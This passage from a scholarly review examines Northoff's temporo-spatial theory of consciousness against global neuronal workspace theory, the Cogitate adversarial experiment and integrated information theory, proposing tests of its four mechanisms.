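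The timing doesn't fit well either. Northoff and Zilio cite recordings from inside the brain in which pre-stimulus variability affected the first 250 to 300 milliseconds of the response more than the later part. Baria and colleagues found the difference between seen and unseen trials at 385 to 955 milliseconds, when the influence of the prior state should already have weakened.

### Testing the interaction during conscious perception

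In 2022 Northoff and Zilio acknowledged that nobody had yet reported a direct test of non-additivity during conscious contents. Baria and colleagues had come close to one in 2017. They trained a classifier to predict from slow brain activity whether a participant would report seeing the patch. The classifier did better than chance throughout the second before the patch appeared, and reached 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds afterwards. They concluded that the initial state interacts nonlinearly with the stimulus.

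Their analysis gives some support to this conclusion, because activity on seen and unseen trials moved further apart after the patch appeared. If the patch had added the same response every time, the distance should not have grown. But the researchers sorted these trials by what participants reported, not by the prior state, so a chance fluctuation after the patch appeared could have both enlarged the response and made the patch visible. The prior state also predicted the outcome only loosely. Before the patch appeared, the classifier was significantly better than chance in 5 of the 11 individual participants.

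A direct test would combine the two approaches by using faint stimuli, sorting the trials by prior state, subtracting pseudotrials and checking whether the remaining interaction differs between seen and unseen trials. Wainio-Theberge and colleagues used the pseudotrial correction but had no unseen stimuli. Baria and colleagues had unseen stimuli but sorted the trials by outcome.

Even this test could mislead. In the earlier example, the person sees the stimulus if activity exceeds 100. Suppose the stimulus now adds between 30 and 70 units, with all values equally likely whatever the starting level. When activity starts at 40, the person sees the stimulus only if it adds more than 60, so it adds an average of 65 on seen trials. When activity starts at 60, the stimulus needs to add only more than 40, so the average is 55. Among seen trials, the stimulus therefore seems to have a larger effect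 when activity starts low, although there is no interaction. Researchers would have to show that the interaction on seen trials is larger than the one a purely additive model produces when they sort its trials in the same way.

In later work, the claim still appears to be a hypothesis. In *Beyond task response*, Northoff, Zilio and Zhang only propose that non-additive interaction is important for conscious contents. Koenig and He (2025) studied a related question in *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception*, using two MEG datasets with faint patterns and objects. They found that slow activity and faster oscillations before a stimulus independently influence whether people see it. This result helps identify which features of the prior state matter, but an independent influence on seeing could still be additive.

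### Seeing more or saying "seen" more often

Much of the case for pre-stimulus activity rests on alpha power. As with phase, people who report more faint stimuli when alpha power is low may only be readier to say yes. Besides sensitivity (d′), researchers can calculate the criterion, which measures how reluctant people are to say yes:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the earlier example, where hits rise, false alarms rise from 10 to 15 per cent and sensitivity barely changes, the criterion falls from 0.64 to 0.39.

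The evidence on alpha power is mixed. Hanneke van Dijk and colleagues (2008) reported that it predicts how well people discriminate between visual stimuli. Christopher Benwell and colleagues (2017) found that EEG power before a stimulus predicts awareness of it but not objective performance. In 2021 they reported that low alpha power increases visual awareness without increasing sensitivity. Benwell's results suggest that low alpha power doesn't help people extract more information from the stimulus.

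Alpha power may still affect what people see as well as what they report. When alpha power is low, the visual cortex may be more excitable in general, so that its signals are stronger whether or not there is a stimulus. People would then report more stimuli on both kinds of trial, with no change in sensitivity. These reports might reflect stronger visual impressions, including a few illusory ones when the screen is empty. A person who only became less cautious would produce the same d′ and c, so these measures cannot distinguish the two explanations.

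Experimenters could separate the two explanations by showing two equally faint patches at once, one on the left and one on the right, and asking which looks stronger. If alpha power affects the impression itself, people should favour the patch on the side opposite the hemisphere with lower alpha power. A general readiness to say "seen" wouldn't favour either patch, although the experimenters would have to rule out a habit of choosing one side.

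Li and colleagues' data are too coarse for comparing false-alarm rates at different levels of alpha power. Each participant had only six to ten trials without a patch, so a single extra false alarm would change their rate by 10 to 17 percentage points.

However, Baria and colleagues found that the prior state influenced judgement even without reported awareness. Participants had to guess the tilt even when they had not seen the patch. If their brain activity beforehand resembled their usual response to a left-tilted patch, they were more likely to answer "left". The effect appeared at sensors over the temporal and frontal lobes. The prior state's influence on a judgement therefore does not prove that it helps to produce experience. Northoff and Zilio could say that the interaction was additive on these trials and non-additive on seen ones, but they would need the direct test to show this.

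### The exchange over *Beyond task response*

Northoff, Zilio and Zhang set out the fullest case for alpha activity in 2024, in the journal *Physics of Life Reviews*. They combine two sets of findings. The first shows that alpha power before a stimulus affects the later response and subjective perception, such as how vivid the stimulus seems and how confident people are. The second shows that the variability of alpha activity before a stimulus affects both how far variability falls afterwards and what people experience. They infer that a non-additive interaction in the alpha band is key to making contents conscious.

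The findings on vividness matter more here than those on confidence, because vividness is closer to what an experience is like, which is what expansion is meant to explain. A person can be very confident of having seen nothing, and Li and colleagues found that confidence and awareness went with different patterns of brain activity. But a vividness rating is also a report, and it may change because people use the scale differently as well as because their experience changes.

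In one of several published comments, *Prestimulus alpha phase, not only power, modulates conscious perception*, Krasich, Woldorff and colleagues (2024) objected to the emphasis on power. Two trials can have the same alpha power but opposite phases, and splitting trials by power alone averages over this difference. The objection also blurs the theory's distinction between expansion and alignment, since Northoff and Huang had used phase to explain alignment.

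The focus on alpha looks too narrow for another reason. In Baria and colleagues' data, slow activity below 5 Hz before the patch appeared predicted whether participants would see it, while alpha activity added little. Koenig and He found that slow activity and faster oscillations have independent influences, which suggests that alpha is only one of several factors that shape conscious contents.

In *The role of alpha activity in regulating inward and outward conscious perception*, Zaccaro and Neri (2024) drew attention to the body. People detect faint stimuli better when the heart relaxes between beats than when it contracts, and attending to one's heartbeat increases alpha power. People also tend to time their breathing so that an expected stimulus arrives when the brain is most excitable and alpha power is low, usually while they are breathing in.

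Breathing could distort the results of the pseudotrial method. If people regularly breathe in just before a stimulus, a stretch of recording from a second earlier falls at a different point in the breath, so subtracting it would leave part of the effect of breathing in the result. Wainio-Theberge and colleagues reduced this risk by varying the interval between stimuli from 2 to 26 seconds, which made the next one hard to predict. Their results for power barely changed when they also corrected for anticipation. In experiments with regular or announced stimuli, it would help to record breathing too.

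Zaccaro and Neri also describe meditators with up to 30,000 hours of practice, whose alpha power can increase tenfold during concentrated meditation. Zaccaro and Neri interpret this as a shift of attention from the outside world to the body or to a single object in the mind. If so, high alpha power may mean that a person is less likely to experience a faint stimulus from outside, which is what most of the perception experiments measure, but it doesn't mean that they experience less overall.

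*Intrinsic brain activity and phenomenal contents* (2024) welcomes the argument and proposes an even more central role for the brain's intrinsic activity in conscious experience. Dreams and daydreams give us good reason to consider this. They have contents although no external stimulus starts them, so an interaction between an external stimulus and earlier activity can't be necessary for all conscious contents. Northoff and his colleagues could count internal events, such as a memory coming to mind, as stimuli. But nobody can say exactly when such an event begins, so researchers can't identify a pre-stimulus period to measure.

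Another comment raised the question of what pre-stimulus markers mean for the search for neural correlates. Li and colleagues offer a useful rule, reasoning that a prerequisite of seeing, such as general excitability, should improve both awareness and performance, while the correlate itself should affect only awareness. By that rule, Benwell's results would make pre-stimulus power look more like part of the correlate than a prerequisite, which would support the view of Northoff's group. But a change in people's willingness to say "seen" would also affect reported awareness without affecting performance, so the rule works only after researchers have excluded such a change.

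*Spatiotemporal dynamics of brain activity in cognition and consciousness* (Hoyer, Tewarie and Laureys, 2024) also discusses cognition. It is unclear how specific the proposed mechanism is to consciousness, because a prior state can also affect attention, memory and decisions.

In the 2025 reply, Zilio addresses the roles of phase, scale-free activity and alpha power, the difference between internal and external contents, and the relation to other theories. Zilio distinguishes the "spatiotemporal shaping" of contents, which is supposed to make them subjective, from their modulation by cognitive, sensory, emotional and motor functions. This clearly answers the worry about cognition, but the distinction is hard to test. Low alpha power before a stimulus could shape the content or reflect a change in attention, and the recording may look the same in both cases. To support the distinction, researchers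 would have to hold attention and the readiness to report constant, vary the interaction between prior activity and the stimulus, and show that the experience still changes.

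## Globalisation and report

In the temporo-spatial theory, expansion gives a person the experience of a face or a sound. Globalisation, the later spread of activity to lateral frontal and parietal cortex, gives them access to that experience. Northoff and Huang take most of their evidence for globalisation from global neuronal workspace theory, whose supporters think the same evidence shows how experience itself arises.

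### Early and late activity

From roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, the brain's response is mostly at the back. Northoff and Huang emphasise a "hot zone" where the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes meet, and early EEG waves such as the N100, a negative deflection at about 100 milliseconds. From about 300 to 500 milliseconds, and sometimes up to 800, lateral prefrontal and parietal regions become strongly involved. These regions help people direct attention, monitor themselves, plan and hold things in memory. Northoff and Huang reason that these functions work on an experience the person already has, so they call the late activity a neural consequence of consciousness.

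The order of events does not establish that experience begins with the early activity. The order would be the same if the early activity were unconscious preparation and experience began only with the late activity, at 300 milliseconds. Northoff and Huang point out that the N100, an early wave, shrinks or disappears under anaesthesia, in deep sleep and in unresponsive patients. But by their own account the later waves also diminish in altered states of consciousness, so the loss of the N100 doesn't favour the early activity over the late.

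### Global neuronal workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a global workspace in the late 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned it into a theory about neurons. Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, describes a brain full of specialised processors that work simultaneously and without consciousness on tasks such as recognising faces and locating objects. The workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections in prefrontal and other association cortex. A content becomes conscious when it enters this network, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace can handle only one content at a time.

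Dehaene illustrates this with a car's low-fuel light. A driver who notices the light can mention it, remember it and start looking for a petrol station. The car registers the low fuel too, but most of its other systems can't use that information.

Entry into the workspace is sudden, and Dehaene calls it ignition. Activity from a stimulus first travels up from sensory areas to higher ones. If it is strong enough, and attention is available, workspace neurons send signals back down. These strengthen the sensory activity, which drives the workspace neurons harder, and the loop can then sustain itself. With a slightly weaker stimulus, the loop does not start and the activity fades. Ignition is non-linear because a small difference in the stimulus can make a very large difference to the response.

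Averaging across trials can hide the difference between ignition and a graded response. Suppose people see a faint stimulus on half of the trials. If late activity grew in proportion to the evidence, it might be close to 5 units on every trial. With ignition, it would be about 10 units on half of the trials and about 0 on the rest. The average is 5 in both cases, so researchers have to check whether individual trials fall into two clusters.

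Because ignition needs both a strong stimulus and attention, the theory distinguishes two kinds of unconscious processing. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to ignite the workspace, while a preconscious one is strong enough but unattended. In the "attentional blink", for example, people often miss a stimulus that appears while they are still processing an earlier one.

The best-known sign of ignition is the P3b, a positive EEG wave that begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Workspace theorists have used it as a signature of consciousness because it tends to appear when people report seeing something and not when they miss it.

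Dehaene holds that the global availability of information is what we experience as a conscious state, so in his view broadcasting does not follow an experience. The two theories agree fairly well on the timing of events in the brain but disagree about when in that sequence experience occurs.

| Time after the stimulus | Main activity | Temporo-spatial theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|---|
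| About 100–300 ms | Posterior cortex | Experience, through expansion | Unconscious processing |
| About 300 ms onwards | Lateral frontal and parietal cortex added | Access and report, through globalisation | Conscious experience, through ignition |

### Evidence about experience or about access

Northoff and Huang accept the workspace findings but think they concern access. In most of the experiments, participants had to report what they saw. People who report a stimulus have usually also attended to it, judged it and kept it in memory, and any of these could produce a P3b or frontal activity.

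This is a reasonable objection, but the early activity has a similar problem. The Collège de France's *Signatures of access to consciousness* describes fMRI experiments in which sensory cortex responded strongly to stimuli that people did not consciously perceive, sometimes as strongly as to stimuli they did perceive. Northoff and Huang could say that these people had an experience they couldn't access, or that the activity had not expanded enough to produce one. The participants' reports can't confirm the first answer, and the second requires researchers to define "enough" before they know what people report.

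### Experiments without reports

No-report designs try to remove the activity that comes from reporting. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, describe three kinds:

- People perform a task at the centre of a screen while other stimuli appear unannounced. Many fail to notice them. The experimenter then tells them about the stimuli, which remain irrelevant to the task, and compares the brain's responses before and after.
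- People watch passively while the experimenter infers what they see from involuntary eye movements. When each eye gets a different image, for instance, eye movements and pupil size can show which of the two the person currently sees.
- The experimenter varies the strength of the stimulus and assumes that people perceive the stronger ones more often.

If a difference between seen and unseen stimuli appears only when people report, researchers usually attribute it to what happens after perception. Dehaene (2026) acknowledges in another lecture that such results led several scientists to doubt that the P3b is a signature of consciousness or that experience needs prefrontal activity. The P3b's status is still in dispute, and *Emergent flow theory*, which proposes a different account of consciousness, treats the P3b only as a marker of access in tasks that require a report. Rejecting the P3b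 as a signature of consciousness would not refute the workspace theory, because ignition could occur without producing that wave.

Northoff and Huang go further and say that no-report designs do not show lateral frontal and parietal involvement. This claim rests on not finding an effect, which the instruments may have missed. Stockart and colleagues note that electrodes inside animals' brains have found clear prefrontal signals in no-report experiments, where fMRI and scalp EEG did not readily find them. The animals' extensive training with rewards may have contributed to those signals, but the result still makes such a general claim unsafe.

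### The Cogitate experiment

The largest relevant experiment used pictures that most participants could ignore on many trials. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* for the Cogitate Consortium, which includes supporters of both theories and neutral researchers. The supporters agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

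The consortium tested 256 people: 120 with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two targets, such as one particular face and one particular object. The letters and symbols in that block were irrelevant to the task, and in other blocks the roles were reversed. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test indicated that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures too.

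To find out where the brain carried information about a picture, the researchers trained a program to tell faces from objects in recordings from one task condition, then tested it on recordings from the other. If it still succeeded, the information could not depend entirely on whether the picture mattered to the task.

| What the program distinguished | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
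| Faces from objects, electrodes (chance 50%) | Over 95%, for about as long as the picture lasted | About 70%, for roughly 0.2–0.4 seconds |
| Faces from objects, fMRI (chance 50%) | About 75% | About 60%, in limited areas |
| Which way a face was turned, electrodes (chance 33%) | About 95%, after combining trials | No reliable success |

Adding prefrontal recordings to posterior ones did not improve the program's accuracy. In the posterior regions, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. In prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes recorded a response when a picture appeared.

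The workspace theory had also predicted a second ignition when the picture vanished, because the person then becomes conscious of a blank screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern at both onset and offset. A less restricted analysis found one electrode that did, but its responses came earlier than predicted. Low sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, since the same analysis found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas.

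Integrated information theory, the other theory under test, predicted sustained synchrony within posterior cortex, which the researchers did not find. At about the time the workspace theory predicted, one measure of connectivity showed a link between prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces and objects, but the measure chosen in advance did not.

### Expansion and globalisation in the Cogitate results

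Several of these results fit a split between experience at the back of the brain and access at the front. Participants presumably saw which way a face was turned for as long as they looked at it, yet the researchers found little information about its direction in prefrontal cortex. Information about category also persisted in posterior cortex after it had faded from the front.

The sustained posterior activity fits Northoff and Huang's theory imperfectly. Expansion, as they defined it in 2017, means that the effect of a stimulus outlasts the stimulus, but this activity lasted about as long as the picture. Only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes recorded sustained activity, and most of the others responded briefly at onset. Information about which way a face was turned faded from posterior cortex after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

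The missing prefrontal information is also a difficulty for globalisation. Participants could surely have said which way a face was turned if asked. If access depends on activity spreading to lateral frontal cortex, information about the face's orientation should reach it at least when people report that orientation. Perhaps it gets there only when needed, but the experiment can't show this because it never made orientation relevant.

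The experiment did not test the temporo-spatial theory. None of the three main predictions concerned activity before the stimulus, and the researchers baseline-corrected their measurements of MEG power, a practice that Northoff and Zilio criticise. Every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment also could not compare expansion in seen and unseen stimuli. Posterior activity that tracks a picture's duration might reflect processing that happens whether or not anyone experiences the picture.

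### The workspace theorists' reply

Naccache, Dehaene, Changeux and three colleagues responded in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. They emphasise that the prefrontal response after onset came at the predicted time, however long the picture was shown and even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. They add that an experiment with only visible pictures can't test their central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Both points are fair, and the first contradicts Northoff and Huang's claim about no-report designs.

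Their defence of the missing offset response is less convincing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice, in which the workspace theory only weakly predicts ignition at offset, because ignition should occur only if the animal notices that the stimulus has gone. People may well fail to notice the end of a picture they don't care about, but the theory's supporters had accepted the stronger prediction before the Cogitate results came in.

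The workspace theorists have a more general argument against separating experience from access. Dehaene insists that researchers must record what people say about their experience, because introspection defines the phenomenon they want to explain. If someone has no access to an experience, they can't report it, and we have no obvious way to find out that it occurred. No-report designs still rely on reports. Researchers trust eye movements as a sign of what someone sees because the movements match people's reports in other sessions, and they ask people afterwards to find out whether they missed an unexpected stimulus.

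This argument limits what Northoff and Huang can show, but it does not prove them wrong. A lack of evidence for experience without access is not evidence that such experience never happens. Workspace theorists face the same limit when they classify a preconscious stimulus as unconscious. Dehaene notes that Victor Lamme and Ned Block, among others, regard the preconscious category as a form of experience without access.

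No-report designs may also fail to remove thought about the stimulus. Someone with no button to press can still notice a picture, name it silently and wonder why it is there. They then have access to it, so the experiment doesn't isolate experience from access. But this weakens the workspace theorists' case too, because thinking about a picture could produce the prefrontal activity they count as ignition.

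The Cogitate task makes this a serious possibility. To ignore a letter while looking for a face, participants first had to recognise that it was a letter. Category was therefore a little relevant to the task even on irrelevant trials, and Ferrante and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the task still played some part. Orientation was never relevant, and prefrontal cortex carried little or no information about it. Northoff and Huang could reasonably take this contrast to suggest that the frontal activity reflects what people do with an experience.

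### A separate mechanism or more expansion?

Northoff and Huang list globalisation as a fourth mechanism, but a figure in their 2017 paper presents it as a further degree of expansion. When the response to a face expands only a little, the person is not conscious of the face. When the response reaches the posterior hot zone, they experience the face, and when it becomes "globalized" and includes lateral frontal and parietal cortex, they can report it. The figure therefore describes one process with two thresholds, so the theory would have three mechanisms rather than four.

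Their text is less clear. They describe late activity as "further" expanded, which agrees with the figure, but they also adopt the workspace theory's idea of non-linear ignition, which sounds more like a separate event, and say that its mechanism is unknown. An all-or-none frontal response wouldn't show that ignition is separate, because steadily expanding activity could cause a sudden change once it crosses a threshold.

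A better test would vary attention. Researchers could show people a clearly visible picture while they either attend to it or track moving dots, then compare only trials in which the posterior response was equally long and widespread. If globalisation is only more expansion, the frontal response should be about the same in both conditions. If the frontal response appears mainly when people attend to the picture, something besides the amount of posterior expansion controls access. Globalisation would then count as a separate mechanism, but the temporo-spatial theory would still need to explain, in terms of time and space, how attention lets activity reach frontal cortex, which it currently leaves to the workspace theory.

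## How the four mechanisms fit together and can be tested

Northoff and Huang order the four mechanisms so that each depends on those before it. They call nestedness the most basic because it covers the widest range of time and space. They hold that alignment depends on nestedness, and that a stimulus cannot expand without enough of both. Globalisation comes last and follows from alignment and expansion.

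A later mechanism can also affect an earlier one. Northoff and Huang add that long sequences of stimuli from the body and the world gradually change nestedness, so over the years alignment shapes the activity it depends on. This isn't circular, because nestedness can limit how the brain aligns with the next sound, while it takes many thousands of sounds to change nestedness. A test of the order therefore has to take place within minutes or hours, before the slow influence can matter.

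### One faint tone

Suppose a woman sits in a quiet room and waits for a tone so faint that she hears it about half the time. In the minutes before the tone, slow, widespread fluctuations in her brain contain faster, local ones, and she is conscious of her chair, the ventilation and her own thoughts. The tone lasts 50 milliseconds and arrives when her ongoing brain activity is at a favourable phase. Over the next 100 to 300 milliseconds, the brain's response outlasts the tone and spreads through the back of the brain, and she hears the tone. From about 300 milliseconds, activity spreads to lateral frontal and parietal cortex, and she can press a button to report what she heard.

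The table gives a way to block each mechanism and what should follow if the 2017 version of the theory is right.

| Mechanism to block | Possible method | Expected brain activity | Expected experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestedness | Deep anaesthesia | At most a brief, local response | None |
| Alignment | Play the tone at an unfavourable phase | Normal ongoing activity, but the response does not expand | The room, but not the tone |
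| Expansion | Play a burst of noise just after the tone | The response to the tone starts normally but ends early | The noise, but not the tone |
| Globalisation | Give her a demanding second task | Long, widespread posterior response with little lateral frontal activity | The tone, although she can't report it |

The noise burst is a form of masking. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* describes the visual version, in which a second image keeps people from seeing one shown just before it. Masking is useful here because the mask comes too late to affect nestedness or alignment.

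Making a tone louder should help someone hear it if the problem is alignment, but not if it is nestedness. Northoff and Huang hold that an intense stimulus can shift the phase of ongoing brain activity, so a louder tone could make up for bad timing. No volume should make a deeply anaesthetised person hear it. Everyone would expect these outcomes, whatever their theory, but the distinctive prediction is that the louder tone works by shifting the phase. If awake listeners heard loud tones equally well with and without a phase shift, they would not need alignment to hear them.

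The alignment row also depends on the version of the theory. Since 2022 Northoff has used alignment to explain only the form of consciousness, so blocking it should change how the tone stands out from the room, not whether the woman hears it. But if alignment no longer helps select contents, it is unclear why expansion would require alignment.

### Combinations the order rules out

If each mechanism either works or fails, there are 16 possible combinations. The order allows only five of them: no mechanism works, only nestedness works, only nestedness and alignment work, only nestedness, alignment and expansion work, or all four work. It rules out the other 11, including expansion without nestedness and globalisation without expansion, which should make the theory easy to refute.

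The proposed order of the mechanisms allows an unconscious person to have intact nestedness. The sedated volunteers who kept their scale-free networks are therefore consistent with the order, but they count against the claim that the level of consciousness rises and falls with nestedness.

The mechanisms come in degrees, so researchers would have to decide in advance how much of each counts as working. They would also have to choose a measure of nestedness, since the existing ones often disagree. The main studies behind the theory each measured only one or two of the mechanisms, mostly in different people, so they can't show whether the forbidden combinations occur.

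Epilepsy may be a case of expansion without nestedness. In some people, a flickering light sets off a generalised seizure, and the activity spreads across the cortex and lasts much longer than the flicker. A defender of the theory could say that the person loses consciousness because the seizure destroys nestedness, but then the activity should not have stayed so widespread once nestedness had gone.

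The best solution is to require more for expansion than a response that lasts long and spreads widely. The response might also have to differ between regions, as it must to score highly on the perturbational complexity index. This would exclude seizures, but Northoff and Huang would then need to explain expansion partly in terms of complexity.

Globalisation without expansion is harder to find. People can sometimes correctly guess the tilt of a pattern they say they have not seen, but a forced guess falls well short of access. A clear violation would be an accurate, unprompted description of a stimulus that had produced only a brief, local response at the back of the brain.

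### Predictions about patients

Northoff and Huang also predict which mechanism different groups of patients have trouble with. The right-hand column adds what the order of dependence implies.

| Patients | Mechanism that Northoff and Huang expect to be abnormal | Mechanisms that should suffer as a result |
|---|---|---|
| People with disorders of consciousness | Nestedness | Alignment, expansion and globalisation |
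| People with schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder | Alignment | Expansion and globalisation |
| People with brain lesions that change particular experiences or cognitive abilities | Expansion, globalisation or both | Globalisation, if expansion is abnormal |

Patients with disorders of consciousness have unusual brain timescales and networks, but this only weakly supports the theory because other theories also predict large disturbances in these patients.

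The theory's prediction for schizophrenia conflicts with its proposed order of mechanisms unless its supporters add something to the theory. Poor alignment should weaken expansion and so make experience poorer, yet some patients hear vivid voices. Northoff and Huang describe alignment in these patients as altered, which could mean the brain aligns with the wrong things instead of aligning less. They would then need to specify what it aligns with in schizophrenia, depression and bipolar disorder, since experience differs greatly between the three.

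Schizophrenia does not isolate alignment either, because Lechner and Northoff found unusually long timescales in patients with the condition, and timescales are one of the measures used to assess nestedness. The patients were awake and conscious, so either the change was too small to affect their level of consciousness or timescales are a poor measure of that level.

Focal lesions could provide a better test. Damage to the fusiform face area can impair the experience of faces, but most theories would predict this because the area processes faces. Evidence for the temporo-spatial theory would have to be more specific. Among patients with similar damage, those whose experience of faces has changed most should have the shortest and least widespread brain responses to faces.

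On Northoff's theory, damage to lateral frontal cortex should impair access but leave experience intact, whereas on the workspace theory, damage that prevents broadcasting should also prevent experience. This disagreement is difficult to settle with patients who have trouble reporting what they experience.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts with experience and works back to the physical system that could have it. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) say they think every conceivable experience exists for the one who has it and is specific, unified, definite and structured. They then look for properties that match these five in how a system's parts affect one another.

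For example, suppose two switches each copy their own previous position. Neither affects the other, so cutting the connection between them changes nothing, and they don't form a unified system. If each copies the other's position, a cut does change how the pair behaves. The theory measures the unity of a larger system by the cut that makes the least difference. The size of that difference is the system's integrated information, φ.

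Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain have some integrated information. According to the theory, only the set with the most is conscious, and that set's structure of causes and effects is the experience itself. Another quantity, Φ, is the sum of the contributions of the structure's parts and measures the amount of consciousness. Páleník points out that researchers can calculate Φ only for very simple models. Tononi accepts that a plain grid of logic gates could have an extremely high Φ.

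The theory derives the rule that only one set counts from the definiteness of experience, which it calls exclusion. An experience includes certain contents and no others, so its physical basis must have definite borders. That basis must also have a single time grain, which is the interval over which the system's units update their states. Integrated information is highest at this interval. Without exclusion, one brain would contain a vast number of overlapping conscious systems.

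Northoff and Huang consider their theory compatible with Tononi's integrated information theory and translate his terms into their own. Tononi's "system of mechanisms" becomes the set of temporo-spatial mechanisms, a "state" becomes the degree of nestedness, and "form" becomes the structure that links brain, body and world. The translation of "form" doesn't work because, in integrated information theory, the form is the structure of causes and effects inside the conscious system, and the world lies outside that system.

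Albantakis and colleagues even include the division between figure and background among the properties an experience can lack. They believe people can have such experiences through dreams, meditation or drugs. If a meditator experienced only a uniform brightness, the experience would have content but no form in Northoff's sense. That would be a problem for the order of dependence, because content requires expansion, expansion requires alignment, and alignment is supposed to produce form. Northoff could say that the meditator's brain was still aligned, but then alignment would not be enough to give an experience form.

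### Three kinds of temporal integration

Northoff and Zilio argue that Tononi's integrated information theory covers too short a stretch of time. They distinguish three kinds of temporal integration and think the theory explains only one of them, integration within a single content.

| Kind of integration | Duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a content | 100–300 milliseconds | Separate inputs combine into one sound |
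| Between contents | 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds | The words of a sentence affect one another's meaning |
| Within the stream of consciousness | More than 3 seconds | A sentence belongs to a continuing conversation |

They illustrate integration between contents with a sentence about a mouse in an office that ends with either "broken" or "dead". The last word determines whether the listener pictures a device or an animal, so the experience of "mouse" seems to depend on a word that comes more than a second later. But the listener may first picture one kind of mouse, or none, and change the picture at the end. That would show that people use context quickly, which does not require a single experience to last the whole sentence.

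The boundaries are also loose. Northoff and Zilio put the upper limit for integration between contents at three seconds in one place and one second in another, and a spoken sentence often lasts between one and three seconds. For the stream of consciousness, they cite estimates of up to 30 or even 100 seconds and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested which timescales it involves.

They object that Tononi's theory turns experience into a series of separate frames, like a film, with nothing to join them. Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) have since partly answered this in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, which distinguishes the grain of an experience from the length of time it seems to cover. If neurons update their state every 30 milliseconds and a signal passes along a chain of seven units, the chain always holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds (7 × 30), so its current state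 can support an experience of two notes in order. A longer chain would cover more time. By the same arithmetic, a two-second sentence would need about 67 units.

The gap that Northoff and Zilio identified is therefore smaller than it looked in 2022. Still, the chain is a conjecture, and Comolatti and colleagues say that little is known about where such chains might be in the brain. They also based their choice of 210 milliseconds on convenience rather than on experimental evidence.

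The remaining question is how one present is linked to the next. In integrated information theory, successive experiences seem continuous because the structures behind them are similar. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* objects that a conscious being would then exist only briefly before another replaced it. Comolatti and colleagues can reply that each present already contains the feeling of flow, so experience would feel continuous even without a further link. This explains the feeling, but each being would still exist only briefly.

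### Can the two theories converge?

Northoff and Zilio propose to combine the short-term integration of Tononi's theory with the longer timescales of their own. Their proposal requires fast and slow activity to contribute to an experience together, each on its own timescale. This conflicts with the exclusion postulate in Tononi's theory, which ties an experience to one state at one grain. Comolatti and colleagues describe a present that contains moments of many lengths, but all of those moments still depend on one such state.

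They suggest treating the slow activity as part of the "background conditions" of the conscious system. In Tononi's theory, however, background conditions are units outside the system, and slow fluctuations can occur in the same neurons as fast rhythms. Albantakis and colleagues also hold that background conditions do not contribute directly to what the system is. If slow activity were only a background condition, it would influence experience from outside, much as a prerequisite did in the 2017 version of the temporo-spatial theory. But Northoff and Zilio now want slow activity to be part of what makes a content conscious.

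*The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* suggests another way to combine the theories. The set of neurons with the most integrated information might correspond only to the most prominent content at a given moment, inside a larger and slower conscious system. This suits the temporo-spatial theory well, but exclusion rules it out, because the larger system overlaps with the smaller one and has less integrated information. Northoff and Zilio can borrow integration from Tononi, but they can't also keep exclusion if several timescales jointly make up one experience.

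The theories also differ in how they treat the brain's past states. Northoff and Zilio explain that Tononi's integrated information theory compares the brain's current state with other states it could be in, while theirs compares its state before a stimulus with its state afterwards. Suppose two identical brains reached the same state by different routes. According to Tononi's theory, they would have the same experience, but their experiences could differ if, as Northoff and Zilio hold, the interaction between earlier and later activity helps make up the experience.

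No one can put two brains in exactly the same state, but researchers could approximate this by presenting faint stimuli and selecting trials with closely matched activity after the stimulus. They could then check whether activity before the stimulus still predicts what people see. If it does not, the earlier activity probably matters only through its effect on the later activity, which would favour Tononi's view. If it does, the result would be harder to interpret, because the matched trials may differ in ways that the instruments missed.

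### The claim to unify other theories

The proposed convergence with Tononi's theory is part of a broader attempt to unify theories of consciousness. In *Neural signs and mechanisms of consciousness*, Northoff and Lamme (2020) compare several theories and find that these focus on different kinds of brain activity (resting, pre-stimulus or stimulus-related) and different features of consciousness. They conclude that the theories' mechanisms may partly complement one another and suppose that all of them fit within the brain's overall temporo-spatial dynamics. Northoff and Zilio's 2022 review also presents the temporo-spatial theory as a unifying framework.

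Northoff and Lamme are right that a study of anaesthesia and a study of faint pictures can both be correct without explaining the same thing. The theories themselves are harder to reconcile. Workspace theorists, for instance, would hardly accept a framework that treats broadcasting as something that happens after experience. Northoff and Huang can include the workspace findings only by rejecting the workspace theory's interpretation of them.

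The temporo-spatial theory's ability to absorb findings also makes it harder to test. If conscious and unconscious people differ in their resting activity, that counts as nestedness. If hits and misses differ before the stimulus, that counts as alignment, and later differences count as expansion or globalisation. Northoff and Huang expect to add further mechanisms, and they suggest that predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its input, would probably belong with alignment and expansion. A result supports a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it, and for this theory it is often hard to say what the opposite result would be. Páleník similarly complains that the concepts in theories of consciousness generally are so far from available measurements that people can derive very different predictions from the same hypothesis.

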